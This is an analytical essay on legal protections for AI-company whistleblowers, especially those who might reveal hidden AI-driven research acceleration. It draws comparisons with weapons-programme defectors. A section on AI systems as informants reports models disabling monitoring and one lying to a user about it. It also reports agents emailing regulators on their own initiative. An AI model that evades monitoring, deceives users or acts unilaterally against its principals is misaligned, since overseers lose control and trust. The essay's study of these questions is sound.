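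The bill borrows its complaint procedures from an aviation safety law, which gives employees 90 days to complain to the Labor Department. She can sue in federal court only after filing that complaint and waiting 180 days. Legal 500 describes the bill as allowing six years to file a claim, but that limit is for the lawsuit. Unless Congress clarified this, someone who relied on the six years could miss the 90-day deadline and lose her claim.

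Senator Chuck Grassley argues that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourage employees from going to the federal government. His office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, wrote to Bill Cassidy, chair of the Senate committee that has the bill, to support it. The committee route has not produced a law, and Grassley has tried two other routes.

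In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed protections nearly identical to the bill's as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues called this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They also say the amendment extended protection to contractors, but the original bill already covered them. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single objection can stop. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes senators of both parties blocking one another's bills in this way during the last week before the election campaign. Legal 500 listed the whistleblower bill as still pending on 5 November.

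The defence bill was not finished either. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) said the bill's future was uncertain, mainly because the parties disagreed about total spending and military action against Iran. On 1 December, lawmakers were still circulating text for the final version, and much of the attention was on chip exports to China, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). So at the beginning of December neither measure protected the engineer. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January must start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, which should help the whistleblower bill because three of its six original sponsors are Democrats.

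### Bills that would override state law

For now the engineer depends heavily on state law, and several federal proposals would replace some of it. The Great American AI Act, drafted in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), would override state laws on how companies build AI models for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the provision. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that general privacy, consumer and civil rights laws would survive. According to Trahan's office, the draft would make the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois federal law. Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into 11 bills, including the FRONTIER Act, which covers catastrophic risk. The June draft also included its own whistleblower protections.

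Senate negotiators have discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that AI companies are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The same measure would block states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who also sponsored the whistleblower bill, has drafted the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Blackburn (2026) argued in *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms* that one national rulebook would help the United States win the global race for AI supremacy.

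The sharpest argument was over Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October. It would require companies to test their models and submit to independent evaluators, and would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model. In return, it would override state rules on public risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* notes the technology industry's argument that differing state rules are too burdensome. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, gave a better reason. He said a federal standard should replace state rules only if it is very strong, and the result should generally be stronger and broader than individual states could achieve. He added that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any bill that does not limit regulation. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand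 Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* includes his statement but rejects it, and argues that the draft fell far short of a very strong standard.

Anthropic had said in June that without a strong federal law, states should keep full authority to legislate. *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, an AFP report in Yeni Şafak, says the draft contradicts that statement, but this is true only if the draft is weak. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI wrote on X that it was "pretty reasonable", but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Wiblin objected that the draft left the power to stop a dangerous model with one federal department and one court, and suggested that state attorneys general should at least be able to petition the court too.

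Cimino said that the draft would let states keep their whistleblower laws, but the engineer could still lose her best argument in California, which is that the company broke SB 53's ban on false statements. If a federal law cancelled that ban, California's general rule would still protect her when she reported a violation, but she would need a different violation to report. She might find one under the draft's requirements that companies publish transparency reports and maintain whistleblower protections. That would depend on whether the final law banned misleading statements about risk as clearly as SB 53 does, and whether it covered models that a company uses only internally.

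### If the company simply says nothing

The engineer's case so far depends on one false sentence. Suppose the company's lawyers delete it before the report comes out, and the company declines to discuss its research speed. AI is still doubling the pace of the company's research, and outsiders know even less than before, but most of the laws that might have protected her require a false statement.

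No American law in force requires a company to publish how far AI has sped up its research. Securities law does not help much, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that silence alone is not fraud under the main anti-fraud rule, though a half-truth can be. Federal trade secrets law gives her immunity if she confidentially passes a secret to a government official, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. California's general whistleblower law has the same limit. If she told the state Attorney General about the speed-up and the company fired her for it, she might well lose a lawsuit over the firing, because she would have reported something the company could legally keep secret.

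A company can also have legitimate reasons to keep a speed-up secret. Competitors would like to know how fast it works and which tools make the difference, and SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish if they describe what kind of information they removed and why. If the law protected every disclosure of an embarrassing or valuable fact, companies would find it very hard to keep ordinary secrets.

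She would still have a few options. In New York and Illinois she could argue that the speed-up is a substantial and specific danger, and in Britain that it is likely to endanger people. In the EU she could argue that the silence defeats the purpose of the AI Act. In California, if the company had assessed the risks of its internal models and sent the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary that left out the speed-up, the summary might be misleading, and she would again have a violation to report. As a maintenance engineer, though, she would probably never see the summary.

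The federal whistleblower bill would protect reports of danger, but she would still have to persuade a judge that she reasonably believed faster research was one. A duty to disclose the speed-up would be simpler, because hiding it would then be a violation and existing laws would protect anyone who reported it. Politico reported in November that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. That wording might not cover the engineer's case, since researchers at her company still direct the work and AI has only made them faster. Lau and colleagues write that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by early December, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

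## What carries over from weapons programmes to AI companies

Something close to the invented engineer's case happened in 2026. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It also showed a private version of the report to METR, the non-profit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less definite. The central estimate in that version was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using the private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's main indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

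METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and published the result on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. An Associated Press report, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, quotes METR's view that the August report "overall understates" the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Given that range, Anthropic's public sentence was not clearly false, but it left out doubts that the company had written down.

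No employee had to break a rule for this to come out. METR had far better access than the Americans who visited Dimona, because it could study Anthropic's own measurements and make its own calculations. But Anthropic had invited METR, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A company that wanted to hide its speed-up would not have let METR in.

### Where the comparison holds

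In the weapons cases, outsiders usually knew that something was going on but underestimated it. Outside experts seem to have done the same with AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, the safety researcher whom OpenAI suspected of a leak, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up either. Outsiders can test the models that companies sell, but someone who looks only at those can still argue that the pace has not changed apart from one jump. The acceleration is much clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, three of which the company finished training between July and October.

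But Anthropic was much more open than the Soviet Union. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report. thezvi complains that outsiders should have believed people inside the companies, who had been saying for months how fast things were moving. The weapons cases are a better guide to a company that publishes nothing.

Insiders also told inspectors where to look. Pasechnik's account prepared the British and American team for what it saw in 1991, and Kamel named the site where Iraq had developed its centrifuges. An insider at an AI company could tell an evaluator which unreleased model to test or which internal chart to ask for. Such tips would be especially useful at OpenAI, where the evaluators who signed agreements in November cannot read the company's internal chat and can talk to only some of its staff. METR's first task there covers a single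 training run, a narrower job than the survey it had proposed. thezvi notes that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

Insiders were most useful when inspectors could test what they said, and this applies strongly to claims that AI has sped up research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using Anthropic's best internal model told METR they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. It also reports that the company's benchmark scores had grown over the past year at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The two figures measure different things, since faster engineers still have to wait for experiments to run, so an honest engineer who told a newspaper that AI had made research 12 times faster would probably have been badly wrong. Similarly, Vanunu could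 only presume the reactor's power.

METR had warned about this in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its findings on automated research (METR, 2026). The report had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, its wording and earlier research showing that people judge such things poorly.

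### Where it breaks down

AI employees change jobs often and reporters call them, so they can speak out more easily than weapons insiders who needed an exit visa or had to defect. This partly weakens the comparison between the two groups. More than two dozen people talked to Axios in November 2026, and *The Information* got hold of a description of Astra's design on about the day that OpenAI designated the model critical for cyber risk. But most of those who have spoken under their own names have offered opinions, and nobody is publicly known to have leaked a company's internal measure of its research speed-up.

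Contracts still discourage some insiders from speaking out. In October 2026 two researchers who had left Google DeepMind over Google's military work drew attention to a clause in their British contracts that barred them from criticising the company for life. One of them, Andreas Kirsch, said he had raised it in a formal protected disclosure in September and nothing had changed. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that a Google executive then told staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and that Google removed the lifelong part from new contracts but not from existing ones. British law already voids any term that would stop a protected disclosure, but one employee pointed out that an unenforceable clause may still intimidate people.

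Another objection, which is largely right, is that a research speed-up breaks no treaty and so resembles Dimona more than Biopreparat. One should therefore expect less from a disclosure. Pasechnik gave two governments grounds for a formal protest, whereas Vanunu changed the estimates of Israel's arsenal and almost nothing else. But companies have made promises that Israel never made. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, read Anthropic's safety policy as setting a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and thought the company had already crossed it. Israeli voters had also mostly accepted the bomb by 1986, whereas a disclosure about AI that speeds up AI research would reach American politicians while they are still writing the law on it.

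A speed-up from AI is also harder to prove than a bomb factory. Vanunu could photograph a control panel, and visitors could measure the fermenters at Stepnogorsk. Measuring a speed-up means comparing the actual pace of work with the pace there would have been without AI, which nobody can observe directly. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies do not make structured claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute, and that the science is too young to have agreed methods. An insider's word would therefore rarely be enough without supporting data.

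### Protection and rewards in tax and securities law

All four weapons insiders spoke without legal protection from their own governments, so their cases cannot show that protection makes people speak. The best evidence on whether it does comes from fraud and tax whistleblowing.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them. The share was 41 per cent in health care, against 14 per cent in other industries. Much health care fraud is against the government, and a federal law, the False Claims Act, lets people who expose such fraud keep part of the money recovered. The industries differ in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. The study found no similar rise in the share exposed by employees after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002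 protected the jobs of people who report securities fraud, though it covered only about two years of cases after the act. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

Tax law comes closer to separating rewards from protection. Since 2006 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has had to pay 15 to 30 per cent of what it collects to people whose information leads to large recoveries, but Congress gave tax whistleblowers federal protection from retaliation only in 2019. Even without that protection, people will evidently take considerable risks for enough money. In the 2018 fiscal year the IRS paid $312 million to informants who had helped it collect $1.4 billion. One earlier recipient, the banker Bradley Birkenfeld, went to prison for his part in helping UBS clients evade tax and then received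 $104 million in 2012.

The SEC's programme combines rewards with stronger protection, both introduced by the Dodd-Frank Act. The SEC received about 3,000 tips in the 2012 fiscal year and nearly 25,000 in 2024, but two people sent more than 14,000 of the 2024 tips. Sayidali and colleagues point out that financial whistleblower laws followed disasters (Sarbanes-Oxley after Enron, Dodd-Frank after the 2008 crash) and that neither law worked perfectly from the start. They want Congress to act on AI before a disaster.

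So the evidence is stronger for rewards than for protection. Protection still helps people who would have spoken anyway, and it may persuade some who do not want money. But it would be rash to expect a protection law alone to bring many AI employees forward.

### The chance of a disclosure within a year

The earlier estimates of disclosure rates can help estimate how long a hidden speed-up would stay secret. If N people know and each has a yearly chance λ of exposing it, the chance of exposure within a year is 1 − exp(−λN). This reaches one half when λ = ln(2)/N, or about 0.693/N. With 200 people, λ would be about 0.0035, or about 1 person in 290 speaking out each year.

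That is over 200 times the rate for all of Dimona's staff and about 11 times the rate for its plutonium plant. The chance of a disclosure within a year is 0.3 per cent at the staff-wide rate and 6 per cent at the plant's central rate, or about 20 per cent at the top of the plant's plausible range. At the central rate, the chance would reach 50 per cent after about 11 years.

AI employees are surely more talkative than Israeli nuclear technicians, and the Axios report allows a crude estimate of how often they talk to reporters. The 1,386 people who signed the July letter were supposedly 8 to 10 per cent of staff at the leading companies, implying roughly 15,000 employees. If two dozen of them talked to Axios in 2026, that is 1.6 per thousand. At that rate, the chance that at least one person in a group of 200 would talk within a year is 27 per cent. This could be too high, because some of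 the sources may not have been employees and they voiced a general worry that many colleagues also held, or too low, because it counts only one report's sources.

| People who know | Share who must speak each year for an even chance | Dimona, all staff | Dimona, plutonium plant | Axios's sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 in 290 | 0.3% | 6% | 27% |
| 50 | 1 in 72 | 0.08% | 1.5% | 8% |
| 10 | 1 in 14 | 0.02% | 0.3% | 1.6% |

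The last three columns show the chance of a disclosure within a year. A year is a long time if research is moving at double speed, because the company would make as much progress as it used to make in two. About 1 in 72 of the 200 people would have to speak out each year for there to be an even chance of a disclosure within three months.

The sources may not have acted independently, although the formula assumes they did. Reporters probably approached many of them, and people talk more readily when they know that colleagues already have. This is hopeful for anyone designing a better system, because it suggests that being ready to ask people matters as much as waiting for volunteers.

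### When fewer people know

The table's lower rows may describe the future. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that leaders who want to seize power have always needed many people to cooperate, any of whom could refuse or expose them. If AI systems did the work instead, that check would weaken. The same reasoning applies to a company hiding what its research can do, even if nobody there plans to seize power.

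Company figures show how quickly AI has taken over some of the work. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's leaders put Claude's share of code written, including scripts and experiments, above 90 per cent, and that one employee had not written any code for about five months. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's developers produced on average eight times as much code as before coding agents arrived, though Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the real gain. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that its Mythos Preview model increased output fourfold, which the company also thought was a little high.

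These numbers do not yet mean that fewer people know. Every engineer who uses the tools notices that work goes faster, so people throughout the company probably know there is a general speed-up. METR found that people still direct the research and AI mostly assists them, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Already, perhaps only a few dozen people know the precise measurement and what the leadership concluded from it. When AI systems can run whole projects, a company could restrict the most sensitive ones to ten people.

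Biopreparat's offensive programme needed thousands of scientists and technicians, and the KGB had to keep them quiet. A company that needed only ten researchers for such work could choose them for loyalty. If one of them spoke, managers could guess who it was, so anonymous channels would help little.

### AI systems as informants

If AI systems come to do most of the research, they will also handle most of the evidence of wrongdoing. Several studies have looked at whether they would report it. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) describes SnitchBench, a benchmark that measures how often AI agents contact the authorities or the media after they find evidence of serious harm. In a 2025 test, Anthropic gave its Claude Opus 4 model access to a company's files and told it to act boldly, and the model emailed American regulators about falsified drug-trial data. The company and the trial were invented,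 so the test also showed that planted files were enough to cause a report.

*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that how often agents blew the whistle varied widely between model families. Agents did so less often when their task was more complex, or when they had more tools and a detailed workflow to follow, and more often when their instructions urged them to act morally. This makes them weaker informants, because the company trains the model and writes its instructions. A company with something to hide could train its systems to keep quiet, probably more easily than the KGB could silence its scientists.

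*When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (2026) studied a less dramatic situation, in which an assistant comes across a concealed message while doing something else, without being told to look for one. An AI agent would be more likely to come across a hidden speed-up this way, for example while tidying a spreadsheet. Telling the user is much less risky than emailing a regulator, but it accomplishes nothing if the user is hiding the speed-up.

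False reports are the main objection to letting AI systems contact outsiders. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks, of which ten involve real wrongdoing. If they report half of the real cases and wrongly report one in 10,000 of the others, the authorities receive 5 true reports and about 100 false ones. The European Commission of Human Rights used to reject about 95 per cent of its applications, so officials could handle that ratio, but they would need staff to sort the reports. The number of reports would also be misleading, because a thousand copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake. Their agreement would be no better evidence than that of the sources who seemed to support Curveball.

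More worryingly, an AI witness may also evade monitoring or lie. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* mentions two cases in which OpenAI's models disabled monitoring systems while carrying out tasks. In one of them, GPT-6 Astra reportedly lied to the user about it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells the model to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, because the company does not think Claude's judgement is good enough and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. That seems right for the present, but it leaves the company as the only judge of when its own systems may report on it.

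A more promising use for AI is the "Evaluation Bot" described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which would examine a company's sensitive data and release only a harmless final result. To measure a research speed-up, it might release a single number calculated from internal benchmark scores. The paper rates the feasibility as medium and expects it to take one to four years. Both sides would have to trust the bot and agree on a method, and METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much the answer would depend on that method.

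### The proposals against the record

Private staff interviews have the best support. METR asked for them in a proposal published in October 2026, along with timely publication and openness about limits on access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. It had already interviewed key employees in 2025 for its review of Anthropic's risk report. Interviews are far more likely to expose a secret than waiting for a volunteer. If an evaluator questions 15 people who know the secret, and each has only a 5 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is 54 per cent.

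But the evaluator has to choose the 15, and their managers must not find out who said what. This can fail, as it did in Iraq. From November 2002, UN inspectors had the right to interview Iraqi scientists in private and to take them and their families abroad. On 7 March 2003 Hans Blix, who then led the inspectors, told the Security Council that they had asked 38 people for private interviews and only 10 had accepted on the UN's terms. Iraq had no hidden weapons, though many governments took this reluctance as a sign of them. Frightened people refuse interviews whether or not there is a secret, so an evaluator should not read much into a refusal.

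AI employees have less to fear, but the October dismissals gave them a reason for caution. Jasmine Wang said she worried that staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". OpenAI's rule that Apollo may not publish employees' unconfirmed remarks is tolerable for interviews if Apollo can look for the evidence itself, but it would be much worse if Apollo had no access to documents.

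Rewards for whistleblowers have the best evidence from other fields but fit this problem badly. The SEC and the IRS pay informants out of the money they collect, and a lawful speed-up in AI development produces no fine to share. Even if California paid a reward of 10 to 30 per cent for violations of SB 53, the maximum penalty of $1 million would yield at most $300,000, while Daniel Kokotajlo thought he was risking $1.7 million in equity. A fixed reward paid from public funds, like the million dollars Leo Szilard proposed, would not depend on a fine. It would also attract fabricators like Curveball, so the authority should pay only after it has confirmed the information.

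Anonymous channels are inexpensive, and several now exist. According to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), the state's attorney general urged AI workers in September 2026 to report such practices through a secure portal that accepts anonymous complaints. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert study for the state, had suggested that staff might report to a company's board or a designated government body through secure and possibly anonymous channels. The weapons cases suggest that anonymous reports can be easier to dismiss. The unnamed sources of 1967 were largely right about Dimona, but an American team contradicted them within weeks. The same information from Vanunu was convincing partly because reporters could question him and check where he had worked. A channel that lets officials ask follow-up questions, as the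 EU's does, deals with part of this problem.

Legal aid could do a lot for an AI employee, because her protection depends heavily on which office she works in, what she reports and to whom. It would have done nothing for Pasechnik, who needed a passport and a friendly embassy. A lawyer could tell a San Francisco engineer that she might be protected if she went to the Attorney General but would not be if she went to METR. A lawyer might also have told Korbak to keep his messages. The advice is not much use unless it comes before the disclosure.

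All of these depend on a recipient who can check the claim. British specialists questioned Pasechnik for months and compared his account with ten years of intelligence, while nobody in the American government took responsibility for checking Curveball's claims. A state attorney general's office can investigate a fraud but would struggle to decide whether a benchmark shows a speed-up of 1.5 or 2.2. METR has the skills, but it needed 11 weeks and the company's help. Its independence is also limited, because although it takes no payment from AI companies, according to KSL, it uses the access and free model usage they give it, and the companies choose their evaluators. The obvious solution is a regulator that can receive the report, hire or appoint experts to test it, and demand documents from the company.

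#### Whistleblowers in international agreements

Recent plans for verifying an agreement between states on AI revive much of what Melman and Bohn wanted in the 1950s. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty led by the United States and China. Each would use its own intelligence agencies to check the other, and a joint technical body would share all its information with them. The paper supports asylum for whistleblowers, and notes that governments may have to agree to treat reporting on AI as grounds for a claim of persecution. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, and interviews in neutral places with guarantees of safety. It rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year.

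That rating is hard to reconcile with the record. A government can sign a promise of asylum within a year, but the promise helps only people who can leave. Pasechnik defected while abroad, and Kamel drove out of Iraq with the privileges of Saddam's family. Thousands of their colleagues had no such opportunity. Secure channels would help more because insiders could use them without travelling.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes the cleverer suggestion of letting employees confidentially read some of the claims their employer has made to the verifiers. The hypothetical engineer could then compare her company's confidential summary, which she would otherwise probably never see, with what she knows. The paper treats staff interviews and intelligence-gathering as the other two ways of learning from people, and points out that only intelligence-gathering works without the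 other side's cooperation. States with weak intelligence services would have to rely on other states' stronger ones, and after the false reports of Iraqi mobile laboratories, many would want to see the evidence themselves.

### Separating disclosure from theft

The companies have good reasons for secrecy. Weeks before the news about the Signal chats, the authorities arrested a Saudi national for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its accounts for public AI models, and in May probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an organisation that holds secrets from several rival companies will attract more capable attackers.

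Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a safety argument as well as a commercial one, because a leaked method could speed up every competitor. It also suits the company, which decides what counts as a roadmap. Anthropic's answer, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is to give evaluators deep access and let them publish reasoned conclusions. It has promised the METR team now working in its offices that it will not veto findings and will ask only for narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public.

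It would be better to limit disclosures by level of detail than by subject. A ban by subject would not work, because the most secret facts are often the ones that matter for safety. For example, Anthropic does not give METR access to its models' architecture, yet whether people can read a model's reasoning depends largely on that architecture. Under a limit on detail, an employee could lawfully say that the research speed-up is about twofold, or that a new model shows much less of its reasoning, but not how the company achieved either. METR partly demonstrated this approach when it published the size of the acceleration while Anthropic withheld most of the causes. Competitors would learn something from the size alone, but little they could copy.

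Other conditions would make theft easier to recognise. The employee would have to report to a recipient on a published list, take no more than the claim requires and receive nothing from a competitor or a foreign state. Heinrich Kieber, a technician who copied client records from a Liechtenstein bank and sold them to German intelligence, would fail at least two of these conditions, even though his data exposed widespread tax evasion. Vanunu would fail because he took detailed photographs to a newspaper, though Israel had given him no list of recipients.

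Insiders are harder to believe when they leave out details. Mirzayanov omitted the chemical formulas in 1992, so outsiders had little to test. An AI employee could get round this by telling the recipient of her disclosure which chart or training run to request from the company, rather than taking the files herself. This protects the files and gives the recipient something to check, but it works only if the recipient has a legal right to demand documents and the company has a duty to preserve them.

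Governments also withhold what they learn. The British public heard nothing about Pasechnik for more than three years, and UNSCOM's note of Kamel's interview stayed secret for more than seven. The rule would therefore need a deadline after which the employee could take her conclusion to the press, without the technical details. Three months, the usual limit in the EU directive, is a long time to wait if the company's research is moving at double speed.
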